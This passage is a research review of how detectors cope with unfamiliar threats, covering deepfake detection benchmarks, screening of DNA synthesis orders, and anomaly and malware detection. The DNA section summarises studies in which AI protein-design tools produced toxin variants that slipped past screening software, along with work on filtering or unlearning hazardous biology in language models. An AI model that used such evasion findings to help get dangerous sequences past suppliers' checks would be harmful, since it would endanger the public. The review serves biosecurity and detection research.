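*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects material that people suspected was fake, whereas laboratory collections contain fakes that researchers made themselves. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit detection service popular with journalists and fact-checkers, and from posts on X that other users had flagged. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. It includes 52 languages, though 78.7% of it is in English. Seven people labeled the files by tracing original sources and checking for signs of fakery, such as lips that did not quite match the sound.

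The team tested three free detectors for each medium, first as downloaded and then after fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples. These are the average ROC AUC scores:

| | Detectors' original test data | 2024 collection | 2024 collection, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Chandra and colleagues report that detector scores fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Their results table matches the last two figures but shows a fall of about 41% for video. Even 41% is a severe loss, because a 50% fall from a perfect score would leave a detector no better than guessing.

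The team fine-tuned the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. Audio detectors recovered most of their performance and video detectors some of it. Image detectors gained almost nothing, probably because they had fewer than 1,200 new images to learn from. Chandra and colleagues do not mention splitting the files by date, which malware researchers do, so both parts probably contain output from the same generators. The recovery therefore measures how much it helps to have examples, and cannot predict how the retrained detectors would perform on the generators of 2025.

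The audio result may also be too favorable. When the labelers could not determine a recording's origin from sources, they labeled it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. The dataset therefore underrepresents fakes that commercial detectors miss. Malware collections labeled by antivirus products have the same weakness.

An analysis of the errors helps distinguish gaps in training data from poor design. Two of the video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, the type of generator behind OpenAI's Sora. Fine-tuning on a set that included such videos cut the gap to 5.4%. On videos with an altered object, place or body, accuracy was 17.4% lower before fine-tuning and 35.5% lower afterwards. Most video detectors are built on the assumption that any fakery is in the face, and training on more examples did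 not remove that assumption.

The best commercial detectors reached 0.79 on video, 0.93 on audio and 0.90 on images. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media and found a similar order. Paid tools did better than free ones, but all struggled, especially with video.

### Images from 291 generators

*How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 versions of 16 free detectors exactly as their developers had released them. Several of the researchers work for the detection vendor Scam.ai. The test images came from 12 datasets with 2.6 million images and 291 generators. The best detector, Community-Forensics, averaged 75.0% accuracy (78.0% in one of the study's tables), and the worst averaged 37.5%.

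Average accuracy across all detectors fell from about 79% on generators released in 2020–2021 to about 38% on those from 2024. It was 18% on Adobe's Firefly v4, 19% on Google's Imagen 4, 21% on Flux Dev and 24% on Midjourney v7. A few detectors were still nearly perfect on many recent generators, while others failed almost completely.

The average of 18% is probably the share of fakes that the detectors caught, with no real images in the calculation, because a detector that called every image real would score 50% if half the test images were real. Ren and colleagues also used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every detector. They found cases in which ROC AUC was above 0.8 while accuracy was below 50%, so some detectors ranked images well but had the threshold in the wrong place.

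### Training data against architecture

Ren and colleagues conclude that matching the training data to the target matters more than a model's architecture, or internal design. Their best evidence comes from three versions of a detector called AIDE, which share a design but were trained on different data. AIDE averaged 66% when trained on GenImage, 63% when trained on images from an early generator called ProGAN, and 57% when trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On a set of fakes from 46 generators, the GenImage version scored 53.5% and the ProGAN version 4.7%. However, matching alone does not explain why the ProGAN version scored 98.5% on GenImage, since most of GenImage's pictures come from generators of quite different types.

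Another detector in the study, DRCT, points the other way. Its developers combined two backbones, the large pretrained networks that turn a picture into features, with two training sets:

| Backbone | Training fakes | Accuracy on Stable Diffusion variants | Accuracy on WildFake, a mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.9% | 52.3% |
| CLIP | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 96.4% | 51.7% |
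| ConvNeXt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 70.8% | 27.0% |
| ConvNeXt | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 67.4% | 27.6% |

Changing the backbone moved accuracy by 24 to 29 points, compared with less than four for changing the training fakes. But the two training sets came from versions of the same generator, so the experiment hardly varied coverage. The backbones also differ in pretraining as well as design, since CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures. Neither family of detectors provides evidence that data generally matters more than architecture. AIDE does show that a design that works well elsewhere can perform badly when there is a large gap in coverage.

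Missing training examples cannot be the only cause of failure, because the performance of detectors that never train on fakes also varies with the generator. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examines one such detector, which adds slight noise to a picture and measures how much a general-purpose model's features change. It assumes that real pictures change less. At one noise level, its ROC AUC was 0.93 on the generator BigGAN but 0.41 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose pictures changed less than real photographs. With weaker noise, the AUC was above 0.5 (chance) on all seven generators, but only 0.53 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

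### Video from current generators

Fakes from social media differ from laboratory fakes in many ways, including subject, editing and file quality. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) controlled most of these differences in *DF26*. They took 271 real clips of one person speaking, had an AI model describe each clip, and gave the descriptions to seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Some generators also produced versions that started from the real clip's first frame. All 2,691 clips are silent, last five seconds and have the same resolution and compression format.

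Nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, had ROC AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on Celeb-DF++, a newer collection of manipulated faces, but only between 0.44 and 0.70 on DF26. On clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, the detector Effort had a ROC AUC of 0.14, meaning it rated the fake clip as more authentic than the real one in 86% of pairs. A detector of face manipulation may find fewer signs of manipulation in a fully generated scene than in real footage.

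Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best detector on fakes from one open-source generator at a time. They used only the official statements, a category with 71 real clips, and tested on the other two categories:

| Source of training fakes | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Kling 3.0 | Average, all generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.665 | 0.766 | 0.710 | 0.760 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.968 | 0.956 | 0.699 | 0.823 |
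| Wan 2.2 | 0.885 | 0.805 | 0.506 | 0.766 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.655 | 0.723 |

This is better evidence about training data than the comparison of released detectors, because the model stayed the same. Training on a small set of recent HunyuanVideo fakes made the detector almost perfect on fakes from two commercial generators it had never trained on. Training on LTX fakes, which were just as recent, lowered its average score. Useful coverage therefore depends on which traces generators share, and a developer can't tell that from their release dates.

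An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, also judged the clips, in 232 sessions. They correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes but also called 24.0% of the real clips fake. If the fakes had been indistinguishable from real clips, the volunteers would have called only about 24% of them fake, so they could still tell many of the fakes apart. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as near chance, but that compares it with 50% instead of 24%.

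People caught only 25.2% of the LTX clips that started from a real first frame, so they had practically no evidence that the clips were fake, but three of the original detectors had ROC AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on those clips. With Grok Imagine, people caught 76.5% of the fakes, while the best original detector had a ROC AUC of only 0.67. People and detectors evidently rely on different traces.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports that 633 of 16,038 generated videos convinced all five people who judged them. Detectors of every type tested were close to chance at distinguishing those 633 from matching real videos.

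### What the older scores measured

A fall from 1.00 to 0.51 is alarming only if the 1.00 reflected real skill at finding fakes. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, checked this with a deliberately simple detector called a linear probe. They took a general-purpose model that had learned from ordinary recordings without any labels for fakes and left it unchanged. They averaged its internal features over each clip to get a list of numbers z, then fitted only the weights w and the constant b in

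score = w · z + b.

The probe can use only distinctions that are already present in the general-purpose features. It nevertheless came close to the best specialized detectors:

| Benchmark | Measure | Probe | Best specialized detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGVDBench (video) | ROC AUC | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Celeb-DF++ (faces) | ROC AUC | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| ASVspoof 2019 (speech) | Equal error rate | 4.8% | 4.0% |

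The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent, so lower is better. Chandra and colleagues also used near-perfect scores on ASVspoof 2019 as the baseline for the 48% fall in audio. Detectors evidently needed little specialized skill to score well on that benchmark, so part of the fall may reflect how easy it was.

Another possible explanation for the probe's success is that general-purpose features capture genuine traces of fakery, and the probe is simply a good detector. For video, Pagon and colleagues trained it on fakes from a single generator, and its median ROC AUC across 31 generators was still 0.925. UFD, one of the detectors in the 2024 collection, helps decide between the two explanations because it is also a single layer on top of frozen general-purpose features, from CLIP. Its score fell from 0.94 on benchmark fakes to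 0.56 on fakes in circulation, so for that detector at least, the features' success on the benchmark did not carry over.

Pagon and colleagues also asked why some generators were easier than others. For each generator they measured the distance d between its fakes and known examples, in the same feature space, and computed

Δ = d(to known real examples) − d(to known fakes).

A large Δ means that the new fakes lie near old ones. On the video benchmark, ranking generators by Δ gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the probe's success, with a correlation of up to 0.94. Some agreement is likely because the distances and the probe use the same features. Still, the result suggests that a benchmark can include dozens of generators but cover only a few kinds of fake.

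An easy initial test exaggerates the drop in the detectors' scores, but their later scores of 0.51 to 0.55 are close to chance regardless of how they scored before.

### Compression and badly set thresholds

Websites compress and resize what people upload, which can blur a generator's traces. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, measured this by testing detectors on the same images before and after processing. Each processed image went through a random chain of one to five operations, such as compression, blurring or an invisible watermark. For a detector called DIRE, retrained on part of the collection, the ROC AUC scores were:

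| | Clean | Processed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Harder images, including proprietary generators absent from training | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Processing the images lowered DIRE's performance about twice as much as moving to harder images and unfamiliar generators did. Gushchin and colleagues attribute most of the loss from processing to real images being flagged as fake, while Yang and colleagues found that unfamiliar generators mainly cause detectors to miss fakes.

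Compression does not explain the failures on DF26. Its real and fake clips have the same format, and the detector retrained on HunyuanVideo reached 0.956 on Veo clips with that compression, so those clips still contained evidence that they were fake.

File formats can also distort a benchmark. In GenImage, the real pictures are JPEGs, which are compressed, and the fakes are PNGs. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage learn from compression and image size, and that removing these cues changes how well they transfer to other generators. When Zhou and Wang saved all the images in one format, the ROC AUC of their untrained methods, which could not have learned these cues from GenImage, changed by no more than about 0.01.

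A badly set threshold is the easiest of these problems to repair. Most detectors flag an image x if its score f(x) is above zero. If a new generator's fakes all score somewhat lower than the old ones, many fall below zero even though they still score above real images. Yang and colleagues move the threshold to the value α that minimizes

P(f(x) > α | real) + P(f(x) ≤ α | fake),

the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. They estimated α from 100 labeled test images and changed nothing else. On GenImage, the average accuracy of a detector called RINE rose from 81.8% to 97.9%. On pictures from GLIDE, one of the eight generators, it rose from 53.2% to 97.3%, so RINE had separated those fakes from real pictures all along.

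Adjusting the threshold could not have prevented the drops in ROC AUC on the 2024 collection or DF26, because ROC AUC does not depend on a threshold. A poorly chosen threshold could partly explain the 18–30% detection rates on recent commercial generators, which Ren and colleagues measured at a fixed threshold. As in the malware tests, a high F1 can also hide a useless threshold. Most images in *VendorBench-100* (2026) are fake, so a detector that labels every image "fake" scores an F1 of 0.88.

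Yang and colleagues also offer a version that needs no labels and raised RINE's average to 97.6%. It looks for the low point between two peaks in the distribution of scores, one for real images and one for fakes. On a platform where one image in a thousand is fake, the peak for fakes would be almost invisible. If the two peaks overlap, no threshold fully separates them. For CNNSpot, an older detector, the best threshold raised accuracy on images from the generator ADM only from 50% to 54%.

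## Screening DNA orders for unfamiliar hazards

Biologists who need a gene often order it from a company that makes DNA to specification. The customer sends a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T and receives the physical molecule. Most large suppliers check these orders so that nobody can buy, for example, the genes of smallpox or anthrax. A dangerous protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it, and ordering the DNA is the first step in making it.

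Known attempts at misuse are very rare. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the supplier Twist Bioscience, said in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. The figure excludes any attempt the company failed to notice. Because so few attempts are known, suppliers have almost no real attacks to train or test a detector on, and researchers have to construct the cases.

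### Matching orders against a list

Most screening software looks for resemblance to known hazards. It typically compares an order with a large database of sequences and flags it if the best match is a "sequence of concern", usually a gene from a regulated pathogen or toxin (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, *Beyond sequence similarity*, 2026). An expert then reviews the flagged order. Suppliers separately check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

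Genes are instructions for proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Each group of three DNA letters specifies one amino acid, but several groups can specify the same one, so different DNA sequences can produce identical proteins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that suppliers therefore screen both the DNA and the protein it encodes. Identity, a simple measure of resemblance, is the share of aligned positions where two sequences have the same letter. The invented protein fragments MKTAYIAKQR and MKSAYLAKHR match at seven of ten positions, so their identity is 70%. Other tools search for exact matches of short pieces or use a statistical profile of a whole protein family.

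The list of known hazards is a reference database, not training data used to fit a model's parameters. As soon as someone adds a sequence to the list, that one entry is enough to catch every later order for that sequence, however rare the hazard is. Image and language models, by contrast, needed many examples of a concept before they handled it well.

Screening software has the same limit as a trained model when a hazard is new. It can only generalize from an entry in its list to sequences that resemble that entry, so it can't distinguish a hazard that resembles no entry from any other unfamiliar gene. The list also reflects its compilers' choices. Abel and colleagues note that most entries are listed because of the organism they come from, so the software flags harmless genes from regulated organisms and can miss harmful ones from unregulated organisms.

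Adding sequences to the wider database does not always help either. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that similarity search becomes less discriminating as databases gain more sequences from relatives of pathogens. Official guidance and legislation in the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU still center on lists of known agents, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*.

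### Proteins redesigned by AI

Protein-design software can propose an amino-acid sequence that differs greatly from a natural protein's but should fold into a similar shape, and so may do the same job. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether screening tools would recognize such redesigns of hazardous proteins. *Science* published the study in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

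Working entirely on computers, the team generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening tools, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their natural form but missed many of the redesigned ones. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool caught only about 23% of the variants.

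Most of the developers then updated their software. Average detection rose to 72% of all variants, and to 97% of those that computer models predicted were more likely to work like the original protein. The second figure is more relevant because a variant that has lost its function is not a hazard. But that figure depends on the predictions being correct. Nobody made the proteins to check, so some of the variants rated less likely to work might be functional.

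Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) later used harmless proteins as stand-ins in a laboratory study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. They concluded that design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its activity and escaped detection. The original weakness is therefore less alarming than it appears from the 23% figure, but screening is holding up partly because the design tools are still limited.

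*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the updated tools also did well on a harder version of the test, in which they were given only pieces of the redesigned genes. Two of the four tools handled the pieces without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the earlier ones. The team judged the patched tools effective against widely used design software.

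However, all these tests used variants from the project that first exposed the weakness, so they provide little evidence of how well the tools would detect designs from later software. Similarly, deepfake detectors retrained on one year's fakes were not tested on the next year's. Detection fell as the designs grew less like the originals, and Wittmann and colleagues expect existing tools to fail if software learns to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. They also warn that a tool that detects ordinary hazards well may be worse at detecting heavily engineered ones, and suppliers have no obvious way to decide which matters more.

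### Predicting what a protein does

The proposed alternative is to predict what a protein would do and flag it if the function is harmful, whatever its sequence. Abel and colleagues argue that this is feasible because working proteins are so constrained. A chain of 75 amino acids, with 20 options at each position, has 20^75, or about 4 × 10^97, possible sequences. Very few of them fold properly and do anything useful. Even for a simple task such as binding to another molecule, perhaps fewer than one sequence in 10^11 works. Physical requirements rule out the rest, so the sequences that work share regularities that a model can learn.

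No list could be complete, because one in 10^11 of those sequences is still about 10^86 sequences, more than any database could hold.

A screening model only has to determine whether it can confidently rule out a particular harmful function, not everything a protein does. Abel and colleagues propose starting with small specialist models, each for a single class of hazard. Each model would classify the function as ruled out, likely, or undetermined because of insufficient evidence, and an expert would review the order in the last two cases. They would begin with toxins, because toxicologists have studied for decades how a toxin's structure relates to its effect. Functions that depend on complicated interactions between a pathogen and its host would come much later.

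One difficulty is that false alarms add up. If each of k models wrongly flags a share f of harmless orders, and their errors are independent, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

Fifty models, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would together flag about 39% of harmless orders. Partly for this reason, Abel and colleagues expect suppliers will eventually need more general models.

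The larger difficulty is training data. A specialist model needs examples of proteins with the harmful function and of varied proteins without it, so it faces the same coverage problem as malware and deepfake detectors. Existing measurements come overwhelmingly from natural proteins and their close mutants, and concentrate on a few well-studied organisms and on functions that are easy to measure in bulk. An AI-designed protein may differ greatly from all the proteins measured so far, and researchers still lack good tests of how biological models perform on such proteins.

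Feldman and Feldman (2025) tested three existing models that predict whether two proteins bind in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*. A virus usually has to bind to a molecule on a human cell to enter it, so predicted binding could serve as a warning sign. On 13 well-documented pairs of a viral protein and its human receptor, one model missed four, another missed five and the third missed six. Feldman and Feldman partly blame the small share of viral proteins in the training data. But many of the 13 pairs were in that data, so missing examples cannot account for all the failures. The test included only pairs that bind, so the false positive rate is unknown.

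### A trained classifier against similarity search

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. It describes a system for checking AI-generated plans to edit genomes. The team tested the system's protein check on 482 toxins, used as safe stand-ins for more dangerous ones, and 362 harmless proteins. An existing protein model, ESM-2, converted each sequence into 1,280 numbers, and a simple classifier trained on other proteins used these numbers to separate the toxins from the harmless proteins.

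| Method | Toxins detected, at about 1.1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Classifier on ESM-2 features | 72% |
| Classifier that sees only the proportions of amino acids | 56% |
| Similarity search | 21% |
| Comparison of predicted shapes with known ones | about 21% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 72% is wide, from 43% to 89%, largely because very few harmless proteins determine the threshold. The threshold allows only four false alarms among the 362 harmless proteins, and each one adds 0.28 percentage points to the false positive rate. A slightly different selection of harmless proteins could therefore move the threshold a good deal. The toxins also belong to families whose members tend to be caught or missed together, so the 482 toxins provide less information than 482 unrelated ones would.

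The second row of the table raises doubt about what the classifier learned. A protein's function depends on the order of its amino acids, which can't be determined from their proportions, yet the proportions were enough to detect 56% of the toxins. That is well inside the main classifier's confidence interval. The team also trained a version to ignore the proportions. It ranked toxins above harmless proteins very well (ROC AUC 0.985), but at the strict threshold it detected 54%, with an interval from 2% to 91%. Ali and colleagues therefore claim that their classifier recognizes function only for the overall ranking, not at the threshold a supplier would care about.

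Comparing predicted shapes did no better than comparing sequences. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the test toxins' shapes being too different from those in the reference collection. Like a sequence database, a collection of shapes contains only known cases, so screening against it can also miss unfamiliar hazards.

The 21% for similarity search comes from a basic search, not the patched commercial tools. The team also arranged the test so that the toxins had no close relatives among the training proteins, which is the situation in which similarity search is weakest. The figure therefore does not estimate how suppliers' software performs on real orders. The classifier is still a research result, since the released version of BioFirewall uses a simpler method with a smaller model.

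### Why test proteins need to be grouped

Keeping related proteins on the same side of the train-test split is nonetheless the right way to test a detector for unfamiliar hazards. Proteins come in families that share an ancestor, and as with malware families, a random split lets a model succeed by recognizing relatives of proteins in its training data.

The remedy is to sort the proteins into groups by similarity first and then assign whole groups to training or testing. Khan (2025), in *SafeBench-Seq*, measured the difference with 427 toxins and 427 harmless proteins. A clustering program sorted them into 597 groups, with proteins in different groups meant to be at most 40% identical. These are the results for the best of three simple models:

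| Split | ROC AUC | Toxins detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95 | 27% |
| By group | 0.92 | 12% |

ROC AUC barely changed, but detection at the strict threshold fell by more than half. The size of the fall is uncertain because the intervals for the two detection rates overlap (20% to 84% and 7% to 30%). The grouped test set has only 146 proteins, so if about half are harmless, a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of about 1.4%.

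Grouping proteins by family may still not show how well a model handles proteins made with design software. The held-out families are natural proteins that evolved under the same constraints as the training families, and a designed protein may differ from both in ways that no split of natural proteins can reproduce. Abel and colleagues therefore want test sets to include synthetic proteins whose function has been confirmed in a laboratory.

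### Gaps that developers create on purpose

Missing data was a defect in all the cases so far, but some developers of biological AI remove data deliberately so that their models cannot help anyone build a weapon. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from about nine trillion letters covering all domains of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans). According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modeling the sequences of human viruses and at making predictions about them. This was the intended effect, and it agrees with the removal experiments on language and weather models.

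*Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied the idea to text by filtering hazardous biology out of language models' training data. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them, so a safeguard has to work outside the developer's control. The study concludes that filtering makes such models resistant to tampering, but Chan and colleagues caution that filtering alone is insufficient because later training can partly restore a missing ability.

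Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training. Chan and colleagues describe a method that lowered a language model's scores on a test of hazardous knowledge and left its general abilities largely intact. They add that a lower score does not prove the knowledge is gone.

Deliberately limiting what a model learns about hazards conflicts with the kind of screening that Abel and colleagues propose. A model that represents human viruses poorly will be of little help to someone designing them, but it may also fail to help a supplier recognize them. Similarly, knowing which changes to a toxin preserve its effect is useful for both design and screening.

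The evidence for this loss is indirect. The closest is Evo 2's weaker predictions on human viruses, which measure how well the model handles viral sequences, not how many dangerous orders a detector built on it would miss. Researchers could test for the loss directly by deleting some hazards from a biological model's training data and retraining it (ablation by removal). They could then build the same screening classifier on the original and retrained versions and compare how many of the deleted hazards each one misses. Safe stand-ins for the hazards would be enough. The loss could be small, because a classifier trained on a few hazardous examples might manage with features the model learned from harmless proteins.

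Tests of general-purpose language models provide limited evidence, because developers also train these models to refuse dangerous requests. Ali and colleagues asked three Claude models to judge the same 844 proteins. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered every time and judged all 482 toxins harmless, often describing them as defensins, a group of immune proteins whose folded shape many of the toxins share. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 of the toxins but only 24 of the 362 harmless proteins. If refusals count as alarms, Opus caught 83% of the toxins with a false positive rate of 8%, while the ESM-2 classifier caught 99% at the same rate. If refusals are excluded, Opus caught 28% of the toxins it judged. Opus evidently responded to something in the toxins, but a refusal could mean either that it recognized a hazard or that it was being cautious about an unfamiliar sequence.

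One way around the conflict is to train only some models on the sensitive examples. Abel and colleagues propose that secure institutions hold these examples and train the detectors, that trusted suppliers receive only the finished models, and that everyone else submits sequences to a screening service. A supplier could then detect variants of a toxin without seeing the ones in the training set. The detectors would still have to be built on a capable model. The BioFirewall classifier, for example, takes its features from ESM-2, a general protein model that anyone can download. If developers begin to leave hazards out of such models as well, the institutions that build detectors may have to train their own general models.

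## Methods for catching threats that the training data lack

To catch a threat that is missing from its training data, a security team can model normal activity and flag deviations, let the detector abstain on some cases, have analysts label a few recent cases and then retrain the detector, or generate synthetic examples. Most of the recent experiments use malware, but the debate over modeling normal activity began with network intrusions.

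### Flagging departures from normal activity

An intrusion detection system searches a network's logs or traffic for signs of an attacker. A signature detector looks for behavior that someone has listed in advance as malicious. An anomaly detector learns what is usual for a user or a computer and flags everything else. Because it trains on ordinary activity, it needs no example of an attack. In principle it can catch threats that are rare, absent from the records, or not yet invented.

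The trouble is that people also do harmless things for the first time. If a detector flags everything it has not seen before, its false positive rate is the missing mass of harmless activity, the quantity that the Good–Turing formula estimates. Suppose harmless activity falls into k kinds and the detector has seen n harmless events. The chance that a kind with frequency p has not occurred so far and comes next is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than 1/(e·n). Adding up all the kinds gives

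expected false positive rate ≤ k / (e·n).

If a detector divides activity into 10,000 kinds, training on about 370 million harmless events is enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. If it divides activity more finely, say by six features with ten levels each, there are a million kinds and the guarantee takes 37 billion events. A detector may need far fewer because real activity is concentrated in a few common kinds, but the calculation shows why a more detailed model of normal activity needs much more data.

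Axelsson used the base rate of intrusions to derive a target false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, then compared it with the test results available in 2000. The anomaly detectors he reviewed, from a 1993 study, raised false alarms at least ten times too often. Across the weaker systems of both types, between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been genuine. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that people stop trusting alarms well before so few are genuine. The best results came from a study of the requests that programs make to the operating system. One of its detectors nearly met the target, although Axelsson warned that the result rested on a single way of selecting data. He also noted that an attacker can introduce malicious activity gradually until an anomaly detector treats it as normal.

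Sommer and Paxson raised a different objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). An anomaly detector flags unusual activity, but an analyst still has to find out whether it is an attack. Ordinary network traffic varies so much that unusual events are common, and most of them are harmless. They also argued that machine learning is better at finding more examples of what it has seen than at finding something new.

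*Trident* gives an example of how unusual behavior can be harmless. A language model judged a harmless, validly signed program to be malware, partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The researchers had the model turn this suspicion into a rule, which flagged 158 (2.3%) of 7,006 harmless programs.

The team therefore kept only rules that flagged none of those programs and passed several technical checks, which left 8,648 of 13,998. Together, these rules still flagged 1.6% of harmless programs in later months. By the rule of three, a single rule with no false alarms in 7,006 cases could still have a false positive rate of up to 0.04%, and the false alarms from thousands of such rules can add up.

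### When unfamiliar cases can be recognized at all

Better engineering can reduce false alarms, but some limits are mathematical. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), studied detectors that train only on familiar cases and must then separate familiar from unfamiliar ones. If a share α of the cases in use is unfamiliar, the detector's overall error is

(1 − α) · (error on familiar cases) + α · (error on unfamiliar cases).

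They call the task learnable if some training procedure, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the lowest error possible for its type of model. It must do so in every situation under consideration and for every value of α.

Researchers have proved that no procedure can learn to detect unfamiliar cases from familiar ones alone if every situation is allowed, because the two may overlap. Suppose 10% of harmless sessions on a network use a remote-support tool, and a new attack always uses it and looks the same. If attacks make up 1% of all sessions, accepting every session that uses the tool misclassifies 1% of all sessions, while flagging them misclassifies 9.9% (a tenth of the harmless 99%), so accepting is better. If attacks make up 50%, flagging is better (5% against 50%). The harmless training data are identical in both situations, so no procedure that learns only from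 them can make the right choice in both.

Fang and colleagues proved that learning can be impossible for models of limited complexity even without overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that it can be impossible for models of any complexity, even if the amount of data required is allowed to differ from case to case. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar. Changing the threshold does not help either, because Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the impossibility results to ROC AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

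Learning becomes possible under stronger assumptions. The most useful is that every unfamiliar case differs from every familiar one by more than some distance τ. Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure accepts a case only if it would be familiar in every situation consistent with the training data. When τ is known, the procedure accepts cases within τ of a training example and flags all others.

The rule never misses an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms approach zero as training data accumulate. If the familiar cases occupy a region of limited size, developers can calculate in advance how much data they need with the same formula, k/(e·n), where k is now the number of cells of width τ or less that cover the region. Garov and Chaudhuri proved similar results for data whose density changes smoothly.

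No amount of harmless data can show whether there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases, because that depends on what the unfamiliar cases look like. It is reasonable to assume a wide gap between handwritten digits and photographs of animals. Malware authors, however, often imitate ordinary software, which narrows or closes the gap. Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether unfamiliar cases that closely resemble familiar ones can be detected, and conclude that developers should not expect one method to work everywhere.

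### A new family that looked like old ones

Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), in *FARM*, tested a detector that relies on such a gap. They trained a neural network on eight families of Windows malware. It compresses 1,830 measurements of a file into 32 numbers, so that each file becomes a point in space. Training uses three files at a time: a file a, a file p from the same family and a file n from another family. If D is the squared distance between two points, the network adjusts its parameters to reduce

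max{0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m}.

The loss is zero once n is further from a than p is by at least the margin m. With D(a, p) = 2, D(a, n) = 2.5 and m = 1, the loss is 0.5, so training moves a and p closer together or moves n further from a. The network also learns to reconstruct the original measurements from the 32 numbers, which keeps it from discarding too much information.

The system then divides each family into clusters and draws a boundary around each cluster, based on how far its members typically lie from the center. It flags any file outside all the boundaries as unfamiliar. Guldemir and colleagues tested it on 500 files from each of eight families that they had left out of training. It flagged 84% of these files overall, including all but one from the WannaCry ransomware family. But it flagged only 20% of the files from the Vobfus family.

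Vobfus often installs other malware, including Fareit and Zbot, which were both in the training set. To test whether this explained why Vobfus overlapped with those two families, the team retrained the model without one or both of them. When they removed just one, Vobfus still overlapped with the other. It formed a separate cluster only when they removed both. So adding related families to the training data can make a new family harder to recognize as new.

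A new malware family can resemble a known one closely enough to be mistaken for it, and the same resemblance can let an ordinary detector catch it. The mistake matters little to a company that only wants to block malware, since software that mistakes Vobfus for Zbot would block both. But an analyst who needs to know that a new family has appeared gets no warning.

FARM missed more files from unseen malware families than CADE, an earlier system, but wrongly flagged fewer familiar files as new. CADE flagged 96% of the files from unseen families, and 64% of its flags were correct. FARM flagged 84% of them, and 84% of its flags were correct. With 500 such files in each test, CADE wrongly flagged roughly 270 familiar files and FARM roughly 80. All the files were malicious, so the experiment does not measure how either system handles harmless programs. A harmless program can also lie outside every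 malware cluster, so a company could not treat this kind of flag as evidence of an attack.

### Declining to answer

An ordinary classifier assigns every file to one of its categories, and its confidence score often stays high for files unlike any in its training data. A detector with a reject option can leave a file unclassified and send it to an analyst. This can help with threats that are rare in the training data, absent from it, or new, but only if the detector flags the threat as unusual and an analyst has time to examine it.

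Two malware systems, Transcend (2017) and its successor Transcendent (2022), decide when to reject with a method called conformal evaluation. It compares a new file with a calibration set of files whose labels are known. Each file gets a score for how poorly it fits a class, such as its distance from the nearest training example of that class. The p-value of the new file for that class is

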